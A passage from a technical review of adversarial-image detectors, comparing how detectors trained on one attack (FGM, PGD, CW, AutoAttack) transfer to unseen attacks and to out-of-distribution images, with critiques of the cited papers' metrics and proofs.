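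## Experiments that vary the training attack or do without one

All the detectors in the transfer tests above were trained on FGM, so some of their failures could come from a poor choice of training attack. Researchers can check this by training a separate version of a detector on each of several attacks and testing every version on all of them. These tests also show whether transfer works equally well in both directions, since a detector trained on FGM may miss CW even if one trained on CW catches FGM.

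### Early tests and two meanings of strength

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues tested whether their detection network, which learns all its weights from attack examples, could detect attacks it was not trained on. On CIFAR-10, versions trained on an iterative attack also detected FGM, but versions trained on FGM detected the iterative attack much less well. They concluded that a detector generalises to similar and weaker attacks. The same year, in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate classifier to tell clean images from adversarial ones. It was more than 99% accurate on the attack used in training, but it missed FGM images made with a smaller step than those in its training data.

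Metzen and colleagues' result favours training on a strong attack, while Gong and colleagues' favours training on a small perturbation. These results are consistent because stronger attacks can make fainter changes. An iterative attack is stronger than FGM in that it fools the classifier more reliably within the same budget, but it usually doesn't move every pixel by the full amount, so its perturbations tend to be fainter. In both studies, a detector trained on faint perturbations also caught heavy ones, but not the other way round.

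To see why, suppose a detector's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. A faint attack raises the score by 3 and a heavy attack by 6, and training puts the threshold halfway between the mean scores of clean and attacked images. A detector trained on the faint attack has a threshold of 1.5 and catches nearly every heavy attack, for a balanced accuracy of 97%. A detector trained on the heavy attack has a threshold of 3 and misses half of the faint attacks, for a balanced accuracy of 75%.

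The numbers are invented, but two features of the example matter when reading real results. First, training on the faint attack improves transfer but also raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 6.7%. Second, the asymmetry disappears under AUROC, which ignores the threshold. The AUROC is 98% for the faint attack and practically 100% for the heavy one, whichever attack is used to set the threshold.

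Other early work tried to make detectors depend less on the training attack. In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro and colleagues feed an image to two independently trained networks and give both sets of outputs to a separate classifier. An attack designed for one network often doesn't change the other's answer, so the two disagree. They reported detection rates above 90% on both seen and unseen attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The design depends on the attack not fooling both networks, but an attacker who knows about the second network could try to fool both.

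### Variation within one attack

A detector trained on the right attack can still fail if the attacker changes the attack's settings. CW has a confidence parameter, $\kappa$, which sets how far the logit of a wrong class must exceed that of the true class before the attack stops increasing the gap. At $\kappa = 0$ the image sits just across the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ moves it further into the wrong class. BIM-a and BIM-b differ in a similar way, and that difference reversed the dropout uncertainty score.

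Lu, Chen and Yu varied this parameter in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They found that LID's performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was very sensitive to $\kappa$. LID performed poorly even when the detector was trained on a mixture of confidence levels, and it was also ineffective when the adversarial images came from an attack on a different network.

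These findings make a single figure for "CW" hard to generalise, but recent papers still report single figures. Of the two 2026 detectors discussed in the rest of this section, one is tested against CW only at $\kappa = 10$ and the other only at $\kappa = 0$. Good results at those settings are little evidence of how well a detector works at the settings in between, or on images made by attacking another network.

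### A detector built on a pre-trained encoder

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its description similar lists of numbers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, turned it into a detector by adding about 0.59 million trainable parameters and leaving the rest fixed. One addition is a small two-layer network, the adapter $A$, whose output they blend with CLIP's image features $f$:

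$$f^* = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f.$$

The other is a set of adjustable vectors placed before the words "clean" and "adversarial" in CLIP's text input. The detector picks the label whose text features best match the image.

Zhang and colleagues train the detector on labelled clean and adversarial images. They present it as learning what natural images look like, so that anything else stands out, but with this training it can also learn the marks of a particular attack. They tested it on photographs of faces with eight gradient-based attacks. The table gives macro-F1 (explained below) for five of these attacks at a budget of 5/255.

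| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.81 | 99.44 | 99.23 | 94.44 | 84.39 |
| BIM | 99.02 | 99.28 | 99.02 | 96.99 | 89.02 |
| PGD | 99.39 | 99.55 | 99.31 | 97.20 | 89.12 |
| TIFGSM | 94.58 | 94.46 | 94.20 | 99.17 | 96.69 |
| TIPIM | 95.80 | 92.42 | 93.53 | 97.53 | 98.12 |

FGSM, BIM and PGD form one group, and a detector trained on one of them loses almost nothing when tested on the others. TIFGSM and TIPIM form a second group. TIFGSM smooths the gradient before it takes a step, so that the perturbation still works if the image shifts slightly, and TIPIM produces a mask meant to mislead face recognition. A detector trained on either group loses several points when tested on the other.

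Of the eight training attacks, FGSM, the usual choice, gave the lowest worst-case result. Training on DIFGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, gave the highest, 94.11%, and TIFGSM came within a tenth of a point of it. Any random variation in the training attack may help, but eight attacks are too few to establish that.

The detector trained on FGSM looks much better on TIPIM if one reads its accuracy, which is 94.47%. The gap comes from the mix of test images. F1 for one class is

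$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the images that the detector correctly puts in the class, $FP$ those it wrongly puts there and $FN$ those it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the clean class and the F1 of the adversarial class, and gives both equal weight however few images one of them has.

Zhang and colleagues don't state the share of clean images in each test, but several pairs of accuracy and macro-F1 fit a share of about 7%, with nearly all errors being missed attacks. Take 1,000 images, of which 70 are clean and 930 come from TIPIM, and suppose that the detector misses 55 attacks and raises no false alarm. Its accuracy is 94.5%. F1 is 97% for the adversarial class, but for the clean class it is

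$$\frac{2 \times 70}{2 \times 70 + 55} \approx 72\%,$$

and the average is 84%. A detector that flagged all 1,000 images would already have an accuracy of 93%. The one trained on FGSM does catch about 94% of TIPIM images, which is respectable, but 55 of the 125 images it accepts as clean are attacks. The 99.80% accuracy it reaches on PGD is a solid result by either measure. (The text of the paper gives 99.80% as its average over unseen attacks as well, whereas the figures in its table average 98.83%.)

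Transfer between FGSM and TIPIM is asymmetric, at 84.39% in one direction and 95.80% in the other, but this pattern does not hold for every pair of attacks. Transfer between FGSM and TIFGSM is almost symmetric, and transfer from BIM to TIFGSM is better than from TIFGSM to BIM.

A second experiment, which doubled the perturbation budget to 10/255, suggests why these cases differ. Macro-F1 for the detector trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM rose from 84.39% to 98.76%, so the detector probably failed at the smaller budget because the traces were too faint. On TIFGSM, macro-F1 did not improve (94.44% against 93.87%), which suggests that the difficulty comes from a different pattern in the perturbation rather than its size. Each experiment appears to use the same budget for training and testing, so neither measures transfer from large perturbations to small ones.

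It is unclear how much of this success comes from CLIP's pre-training. Zhang and colleagues' detector had an accuracy of 99.87% on FGSM, compared with 97.92% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but they report no transfer results for the ResNet. They also took their clean faces from CelebA but describe attacks on CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of the same collection. If that description is accurate, the detector may have learned partly from differences in picture quality. In any case, copies of the clean faces with random noise added, similar to the noisy images Ma and colleagues used, would have been a useful check.

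### Pixel statistics and misplaced thresholds

Asymmetry is easier to see with a much simpler detector. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 numbers without using the classifier under attack. Nine describe the image's frequencies, roughly how much of it is fine detail and how much is broad shape. Another 39 describe the strength and direction of brightness changes, two describe edges and texture, and the last measures the image's distance from a set of normal images. A simple classifier then labels the image clean or adversarial.

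They trained it on FGSM, PGD, CW or DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The table gives average accuracy and AUROC on other attacks for three choices of classifier: a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network (MLP), and a series of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it (XGBoost).

| Trained on | SVM | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
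| FGSM | 97.58 / 98.65 | 93.15 / 99.15 | 92.43 / 99.41 |
| PGD | 97.29 / 98.36 | 95.18 / 99.24 | 94.72 / 99.55 |
| CW | 94.95 / 98.39 | 94.60 / 99.63 | 95.49 / 99.70 |
| DAmageNet | 97.91 / 98.68 | 93.77 / 98.99 | 98.08 / 99.88 |

These averages include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, so they do not purely measure performance on unseen attacks. Still, XGBoost trained on FGSM ranks images better than the SVM does but classifies them five points worse, so its threshold transfers poorly even though its scores transfer well.

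The same thing explains the asymmetry between PGD and CW. XGBoost had an accuracy of 91.60% when trained on PGD and tested on CW, and 99.35% the other way around, though the AUROCs were nearly equal at 99.80% and 99.90%. The model with faint and heavy traces predicts this if CW leaves the fainter traces. The SVM's threshold evidently fell in a better place, and its accuracies were 98.00% and 98.35%.

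A threshold is easy to fix because setting it requires only clean images. Suppose an operator set XGBoost's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. An AUROC of 99.80% means the area above the detection curve is 0.2% of the whole. If the detector missed a share $m$ of attacks at that threshold, it would miss at least as many at every lower false alarm rate, so the area above the curve would be at least $0.05\,m$. So $m$ is at most 4%, and the detector would catch at least 96% of the CW images.

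Yang and colleagues also re-ran two detectors that do use the classifier. Attack as Detection measures how hard it is to change the classifier's decision, and HSGL compares which hidden units an image activates. HSGL's accuracy fell from about 98.5% on seen attacks to between 84% and 86% on other attacks, and the choice of training attack made almost no difference. Attack as Detection's accuracy fell from about 91% to between 82% and 85%. Both detectors transferred no worse when trained on FGSM than when trained on PGD, CW or DAmageNet.

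FeatureLens's good results are surprising because the natural scene statistics detector, which also works on pixels alone, was barely better than chance on CW when trained on FGM. The choice of statistics, the size of the images or the attack settings may explain the difference. The adversarial images may also have gone through steps that the clean ones did not, such as resizing or saving in another format. Statistics of fine detail would reflect these steps, so a detector using them would transfer perfectly between attacks that share the steps. Putting clean images through the same steps without the attack would show whether this explains the results.

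The theory in the paper doesn't help to decide. One theorem says that a clean image and its adversarial version lie apart in the space of measurements by at least the combined difference in two of the measurements. This holds for any two lists of numbers. A second theorem separates the pair with a boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line

$$w = \phi(x') - \phi(x),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the measurements. Any two distinct points allow such a boundary, but each pair gets its own, whereas a detector needs one boundary for all images.

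In another test, on images altered to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests, accuracy rose from 86.82% at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, to 94.83% at 64/255 and 98.20% with no limit. The paper says DAmageNet was reserved for testing, but its results include detectors trained on it.

### Response profiles of vision-language models

CLIP can also classify images without further training, by comparing the image with a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picking the best match. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, attack this kind of classifier and detect the attacks by comparing the image with other text. They use 70 general prompts in seven categories (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants), which give a list of 70 similarities, $s(x)$.

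An attack on the class "dog" moves the image's features, and the similarities to unrelated prompts move with them. The detector condenses the list into 43 numbers. Of these, 28 summarise the similarities within each category. Others compare the list with clean images, using a Mahalanobis distance, or record how much it changes when the image shifts, blurs or changes contrast slightly. One group uses the fact that an image should match related prompts about equally well. If $L$ is a matrix that records which prompts are close in meaning,

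$$E(x) = s(x)^\top L\, s(x)$$

adds up the squared differences between related prompts, so a high value marks an inconsistent response. A small neural network turns the 43 numbers into a score.

To test transfer, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained this network on PGD alone. They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with three versions of CLIP. The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and CLIP version. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum, and Flow bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. The last column is the AUROC of CLIP's highest class probability, a score that requires no training on attacks.

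| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| CW | 98.1 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |

No single result fell by more than ten points, which compares well with many of the detectors trained on FGM. Flow is the easiest attack to detect if the detector was trained on it, but the hardest otherwise. This is reasonable because Flow is the only attack here that works differently from PGD.

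AutoAttack is probably the closest attack in the table to PGD, although it looks like the most demanding test. Its standard version passes an image to the next attack only if the earlier ones have failed. On an undefended classifier, the first attack, APGD, usually succeeds, so few images reach Square, the query-only attack. On Tiny ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard version with a 20-step iterative attack. The small loss on AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of transfer to query-only attacks.

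The study doesn't show whether transfer is symmetric, because PGD is the only training attack in its transfer test. It also doesn't show which of the 43 numbers transfer. On images from PGD, the attack seen in training, adding the group of numbers that measures the reaction to small image changes raised AUROC from 94.69% to 97.78%, the largest gain from any single group. That group might be the most general, since feature squeezing relies on a similar effect and transferred well from FGSM, but the comparison covers only PGD. The paper compares the detector with LID, kernel density and the Mahalanobis score on the same encoder, but only under detector-aware attacks.

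### Detection without attack examples

The last column of that table raises the possibility of skipping attack examples altogether. In 10 of the 36 comparisons on unseen attacks, the highest class probability beat the detector trained on PGD. Which one wins depends far more on the dataset than on the attack. These are the AUROCs with one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, with the PGD-trained detector first and the highest class probability second:

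| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 90.35 / 70.39 | 93.40 / 62.62 | 98.71 / 99.98 |
| MI-FGSM | 95.07 / 92.59 | 94.06 / 69.69 | 99.50 / 99.88 |
| Flow | 96.60 / 94.04 | 92.30 / 74.82 | 96.56 / 99.45 |
| AutoAttack | 97.84 / 94.37 | 98.52 / 88.20 | 99.81 / 99.96 |

A plausible explanation is CLIP's confidence on clean images. With ten easy classes, CLIP gives its top class a probability near 100% on most clean photographs, so an attack that ends with high confidence in a wrong class produces similar confidence. With 200 classes and small pictures, its top probability on clean images should be lower and more spread out. An attack that keeps raising the logit of a wrong class would then produce a confidence that clean images rarely reach.

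If this is correct, high confidence is the sign of abnormality on Tiny ImageNet, the opposite of the usual rule for OOD images. The paper doesn't state which direction it used, or whether it used the same one throughout. Choosing the direction for each attack would require examples of that attack, so the figures in the last column may overstate what a defender without such examples could achieve. None of those figures is below 50%, so they are consistent with a single direction per dataset.

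The highest class probability is also faster to compute, taking about 6 milliseconds per image against 29 for the full response profile, which needs four passes through the encoder. But on STL-10, this method, which uses no attack examples, separates CW from clean images less well than a detector trained on PGD. The response profile contains information that separates them with an AUROC of 98%. The PGD-trained detector uses most of that information, while the highest class probability contains little of it.

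A detector can avoid choosing a direction by flagging scores that are either unusually high or unusually low, as Karkar and colleagues' transport cost range does. A defender could also combine the approaches by training on an attack such as PGD and setting the threshold on clean images alone, as with FeatureLens. This still requires attack examples for training, but not for setting the threshold, which was the part that transferred worst in the FeatureLens experiments.

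### Patches, query-only attacks and a proof

Most of these tests cover a narrow range of attacks. The table shows the attack families used to test each recent detector, including one detector that the rest of this section describes.

| Detector | Gradient attacks | CW | Bending or rotation | Query-only | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with adapter | unseen | no | no | no | no |
| FeatureLens | unseen | unseen | no | no | no |
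| Response profiles | unseen | unseen | unseen | only within AutoAttack | no |
| Prime quantization | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A patch attack covers part of the image with a conspicuous pattern and leaves the other pixels unchanged. A detector trained to detect faint noise over the whole image won't necessarily detect a patch, and vice versa. The results for all four detectors come from the people who developed them.

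*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest set of attacks. Its detector represents each image in two spaces. The first, $Z$, contains the classifier's features, and the second, $P$, contains the image with every pixel value rounded to a nearby prime number. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for each pixel value decides whether it goes down to 0.37 or up to 0.41.

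The idea is that an attack moves the image a long way in $Z$ but only slightly in $P$, so its neighbours in the two spaces no longer match. Kaul and colleagues measure this mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance, which pairs up the points of two sets as well as possible, then penalises every case where two points are close together in one set and their partners are far apart in the other. The detector computes three such measures of mismatch for an image's nearest neighbours and three for a fixed set of cluster centres. An SVM turns these six numbers into a decision.

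On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy was 97.8% on PGD, 97.0% on CW, 97.6% on Square and 98.0% on patches. Only Gaussian blur fell below 95%, at 85.7%. The paper's description of the set-up doesn't specify which attacks supplied the SVM's training examples, so these figures don't establish transfer to unseen attacks. Several of the 13 "attacks" also aren't adversarial, because the perturbation isn't deliberately chosen. They include a fixed blur, an 8-degree rotation and random changes to five pixels.

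Kaul and colleagues describe their theory as the first to guarantee when detection must succeed. Its central result concerns the nearest neighbours of an attacked image. Suppose that in $Z$ these fall into an inner group and an outer group, with a gap $\gamma$ between their distances from the image, and that $\theta$ is the share in the outer group. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two neighbours in $P$. Then

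$$\mathrm{GW}^2 \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\big(\max(\gamma - D,\,0)\big)^2.$$

The bound is correct but uninformative when $D$ is at least as large as $\gamma$. In the paper's illustration $\gamma$ is 3.567, so the bound is informative only if all the neighbours in $P$ are less than 3.567 apart. The final theorem, on the difference between clean and attacked images, has the same limitation, because it defines the guaranteed margin as zero whenever its bounds overlap.

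The paper further claims that the margin grows with the square of the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. This would need an assumption that attacks move an image's features by at least some amount. The assumption it makes is the opposite, that on average they move them by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. When the appendix writes $\gamma$ in terms of clean images and the size of the attack, larger perturbations make the guarantee weaker:

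$$\gamma \ge \max\big(\Delta - 2(c\,\varepsilon + 1),\,0\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two groups of neighbours before the attack, $c$ is a constant, and the 1 appears whenever the attack changes the predicted class. A supporting bound also requires the attacked image to keep the original's nearest neighbours, but the detector relies on those neighbours changing. The other assumptions, such as a known limit on the gaps between primes, are less of a problem. The support for this detector therefore has to come from its experiments.

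Some of the experiments are hard to reconcile with the explanation. With four decimal places, the largest gap between primes is 36, so rounding changes a pixel value by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image (0.0039). At this resolution $P$ is almost the original image, and at eight decimal places the change is a few millionths at most. Yet the detector's accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every setting from three to eight places, which suggests that the detector doesn't work by absorbing small perturbations. Comparing neighbours in the classifier's features with neighbours in plain pixels might be enough to detect an attack, since an attack barely moves the image in pixel space. But when Kaul and colleagues replaced the primes with evenly spaced values, accuracy fell from 94% to 62%. Unless the even spacing was much coarser, the two versions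 should have performed almost identically.

The comparison with older detectors also calls for caution. The thresholds for the Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing allowed false alarm rates of 15% and 20% on training data. If those rates hold in testing, accuracy on a balanced test set can't exceed 92.5% and 90%, even if the detectors catch every attack. For the Mahalanobis detector on Square, the paper reports an AUROC of 55%, but its reported precision of 88% and recall of 89% imply an AUROC of at least 78%. These figures can't all come from the same scores on the same images. The closest competitor, a 2023 detector that probes each image with many perturbations, was within 0.3 points of the new detector on PGD but 7.9 points below it on patches.

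## Experiments that test one detector on both kinds of input

If a classifier might receive both attacked photographs and photographs of unfamiliar objects, its operator would rather run one detector than two. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that a single mechanism needs less computation and is easier to maintain. But most of the methods in their survey that handle both kinds of input train the classifier to label attacked images correctly, and flag only the OOD ones.

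Researchers who use one detector for both tasks may be making one of three claims. The first is only that the same score works for both tasks after separate tuning. The second is that one fitted detector, with the same layer weights, direction and threshold, works for both. The third is that training a detector on examples from one task helps it on the other, even if training on the right task would have worked better. Karunanayake and colleagues describe earlier joint detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector, as one method with different weights and thresholds for each task, which fits the first claim.

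### Tuning on attacks and testing on new classes

Lee and colleagues tested whether the parameters could be shared as well. They tuned the Mahalanobis detector's step size and layer weights twice for every pair of training set and OOD set, first on clean images and OOD images held out from that pair, and then on clean images and their FGSM versions. The class means and covariance stayed the same, so any difference between the results comes from the step size and layer weights.

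The table gives the share of OOD images that the detector caught at a 5% false alarm rate, first when it was tuned on OOD images, then when it was tuned on FGSM images. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Classifier trained on | OOD images | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 96.4 / 75.8 | 90.8 / 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 97.1 / 95.5 | 95.0 / 94.9 |
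| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 / 98.1 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 91.9 / 41.9 | 82.5 / 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 / 70.3 | 86.6 / 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 / 56.6 | 91.4 / 91.4 |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 / 94.1 | 96.8 / 97.5 |
| house numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 99.9 / 99.2 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| house numbers | LSUN | 99.9 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 |

In 13 of the 18 combinations, tuning on FGSM lowered the detection rate by less than five points. In the other five, it lowered the rate by between 20 and 50 points. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector tuned on FGSM missed 58 of every 100 house numbers, while the one tuned on house numbers missed 8. The layer scores evidently contain the information needed to detect house numbers, but the detector uses it poorly with the parameters learned from FGSM. The experiment changed the step size and the layer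 weights together, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

The loss looks smaller in AUROC, which fell from 98.4% to 84.4% for the same network and house numbers. With LSUN as the OOD set, the detector tuned on FGSM still had a higher AUROC than the highest class probability (82.3% against 75.8%), but it had a lower AUPR when clean images counted as positive (70.3% against 77.6%). This can happen when some OOD images receive the most normal scores, because AUPR heavily penalises errors at that end of the ranking.

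Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned on FGSM, outperforms even a version of ODIN tuned on OOD images. Its detection rate is higher than ODIN's in 15 of the 18 combinations, and in the other three the OOD images are all house numbers.

Tuning on FGSM can still be better than not tuning. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the basic Mahalanobis score, which has no step size or layer weights to tune, caught 54.5% of house-number images. Tuning on FGSM raised this to 75.8%, about half of the gain from tuning on house-number images. This is direct evidence that attack examples can help with OOD detection, but it covers only one network and one OOD set.

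Tuning ODIN on the same examples was useless or harmful in several cases. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN tuned on FGSM caught 12.2% of house numbers, while the highest class probability caught 20.3%. With the DenseNet trained on house numbers, ODIN's results matched those of the highest class probability exactly on all three OOD sets. The tuning presumably chose a temperature of 1 and a step size of zero, which makes ODIN identical to that simpler score.

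### Which layers detect which images

Layer weights learned from attacks should work for OOD images if attacked and OOD images stand out in the same layers. Lee and colleagues measured the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at each block of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. For LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and DeepFool images, scores from earlier blocks often separated clean from abnormal inputs better than scores from the final features. They do not list images of house numbers among these examples.

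This fits the DenseNet results. If FGSM images also stand out in early layers, a detector tuned on them will emphasise the layers that suit LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The DenseNet lost practically nothing on those two sets, and its largest loss was on house numbers. It is less clear why early layers should detect photographs of ordinary scenes at all. Lee and colleagues shrank both sets to 32 × 32 pixels, which can leave faint traces that CIFAR images lack. If the detector responded to these traces, it was doing something closer to adversarial detection than to recognising new classes.

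The explanation works less well for the ResNet, which lost 34 points on LSUN when trained on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues report similar overall trends across layers for the ResNet, but they show layer-by-layer results only for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

The losses also weren't consistently larger on OOD images than on another attack. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, tuning on FGSM instead of the test images lowered AUROC by 13.5 points on DeepFool but by only 3.6 on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC by 3.3 points on DeepFool and 14.0 on house numbers.

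An operator could also run two versions of the detector, one tuned on attacks and one on OOD images, instead of sharing parameters. Both would use the same class means and covariances, but different step sizes would require separate passes through the network. If each version wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, the pair would flag up to 10%, so both would need stricter thresholds. That is a moderate drawback compared with missing 58 out of 100 house numbers.

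### Training on attacks and testing on house numbers

Karkar and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which neither the features nor the decision rule depended on the OOD images used for testing. They trained detectors to separate a network's clean images from either attacked images or real OOD images, then tested them on images of house numbers. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on clean images and house numbers.

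| Network trained on | Second set | Transport | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 97.46 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW images | 91.38 | 83.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | CW images | 92.92 | 85.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack images | 75.32 | 78.82 |

The transport detector trained on CW images of CIFAR-10 classified 97.42% of inputs correctly when tested on CW and 91.38% when tested on house numbers, with no adjustment for house numbers. This is the best evidence among these experiments that one fitted detector can do both tasks with the same threshold.

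Training on real OOD images still worked better than training on adversarial ones. With CIFAR-100 images as the second training set, the transport detector made errors on 2.5% of inputs in the house-number test, compared with 8.6% after training on CW. When set to catch 95% of house numbers, it also flagged 2.7% of clean images after training on CIFAR-100 and 6.7% after training on CW. Adversarial images are easier to obtain, though, because anyone with the classifier and its clean images can generate them.

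Training the Mahalanobis detector on CW brought no obvious benefit. Its AUROC on house numbers was 88.04%, while in Lee and colleagues' tests, using the highest class probability as the score gave 89.9% on the same pair of datasets with a different ResNet. The transport detector reached 96.29%, well above both. A fairer test would compare all the scores on one network.

House numbers are also easy to detect because they are far-OOD for both networks. The Mahalanobis detector trained on CIFAR-100 images did better on house numbers, which were not in its training data, than on CIFAR-100 (91.28% against 86.88%). Karkar and colleagues did not test the CW-trained detector on CIFAR-100 images, so their results don't show whether training on attacks helps with near-OOD images.

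The transport detector's 98.30% accuracy at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 deserves some caution because the two datasets are so similar. Training on CIFAR-100 examples makes the task easier. Preparing the datasets differently, such as by standardising each by its own average colour, could also produce high accuracy.

### Why AutoAttack made a poor training set

Karkar and colleagues rightly conclude from the gap between CW and AutoAttack that the choice of attack matters, but part of the gap probably comes from unaltered images in the AutoAttack set. AutoAttack's standard software normally leaves unchanged any image that the classifier already gets wrong. The CIFAR-100 network was 74.4% accurate, so about a quarter of the images counted as attacked would have been clean.

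Karkar and colleagues' figures for seen attacks agree with this. On this network, the transport detector caught every AutoAttack image that fooled the classifier, wrongly flagged 4.0% of clean images and had an accuracy of 84.90%. Since half of the test images were clean, the share of all AutoAttack images that it caught was

$$2 \times 84.9 - (100 - 4.0) = 73.8\%.$$

This nearly equals the network's accuracy, so the images that the detector "missed" were probably ones that AutoAttack had not altered. A detector trained on this set is trained on many unaltered photographs labelled "attacked", which could easily weaken what it learns about house numbers. Repeating the test without the unaltered images would show how much of the gap to CW remains.

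When Karkar and colleagues trained the networks with the transport penalty, the CW-trained transport detector's accuracy on house numbers fell from 91.38% to 85.46% for CIFAR-10 and from 92.92% to 85.94% for CIFAR-100. Its AUROC hardly changed, going from 96.29% to 96.12% for CIFAR-10 and from 95.17% to 94.84% for CIFAR-100. The detector still ranked the images about as well, but its threshold no longer suited them. This probably also explains why the penalty made the detector perform worse on unseen attacks.

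### Sixteen OOD detectors against four attacks

The opposite approach is to test detectors designed for OOD images on adversarial attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) does this with 16 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark, all of which add a score to an already trained classifier. Lorenz and colleagues did not propose any of the 16, so the results are an independent check.

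The four attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD changes only the pixels in a randomly placed square, 8 pixels wide on CIFAR images and 60 on ImageNet, but it can change them without limit, so the result is visible. All four attacks target the classifier and are not designed to evade the detector.

The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors, first with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest training images. The relative Mahalanobis score is a later variant of Lee and colleagues' score.

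| Detector | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 81.14 / 70.45 | 43.62 / 4.08 | 86.85 / 60.76 | 74.68 / 22.21 |
| Energy | 81.04 / 74.42 | 39.61 / 0.12 | 84.71 / 63.79 | 73.80 / 10.64 |
| ODIN | 83.16 / 72.56 | 33.25 / 0.91 | 83.99 / 65.46 | 74.11 / 15.89 |
| KNN | 82.08 / 68.43 | 69.18 / 55.74 | 85.84 / 58.09 | 75.02 / 48.40 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.22 / 52.93 | 84.48 / 99.95 | 79.60 / 49.18 | 69.86 / 89.98 |
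| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.66 / 73.33 | 82.70 / 95.23 | 85.75 / 65.11 | 75.84 / 50.99 |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate, but say the two Mahalanobis scores can partly detect FGSM, PGD and masked PGD on ImageNet. Their figures support a narrower claim. Both scores detect PGD. The original score also detects masked PGD but is close to chance on FGSM. The relative score is close to chance on masked PGD, and energy slightly beats it on FGSM.

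"Inadequate" also covers two very different failures. A detector may be unable to separate attacked images from clean ones, or it may separate them but rank them in the wrong order. On ImageNet, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% on PGD, which is the second failure. Energy, at 0.12%, separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but ranks the PGD images as more normal. Dropout uncertainty showed the same reversal on BIM-b. This happens because OOD detectors flag low confidence, while PGD keeps raising the network's confidence in a wrong class.

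Reversing the energy score would catch PGD attacks but accept OOD images, so the two tasks could use the same score but would need to flag opposite ends of it. Flagging both very high and very low energy might catch both kinds of input on ImageNet, though Lorenz and colleagues did not test this.

### How PGD can look normal to one score and abnormal to another

Lorenz and colleagues, citing earlier studies, attribute the Mahalanobis scores' partial success to their use of the feature covariance. The covariance may help, but it can't fully explain their success, because the same covariance didn't help the original score detect FGSM or DeepFool on ImageNet.

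How far each attack pushes the features is a more promising explanation. Suppose that a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs of dogs, and that the network's logit for "dog" rises with it. PGD alters a photograph of a cat until the feature reaches 25. The logit for "dog" is then higher than for any real dog, so energy rates the image as extremely normal. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the dog average is

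$$\frac{(25-10)^2}{1^2} = 225,$$

which is extremely abnormal. FGSM or DeepFool might leave the feature at 8. The squared distance is then only 4, which many clean dogs would exceed if the score combined hundreds of features.

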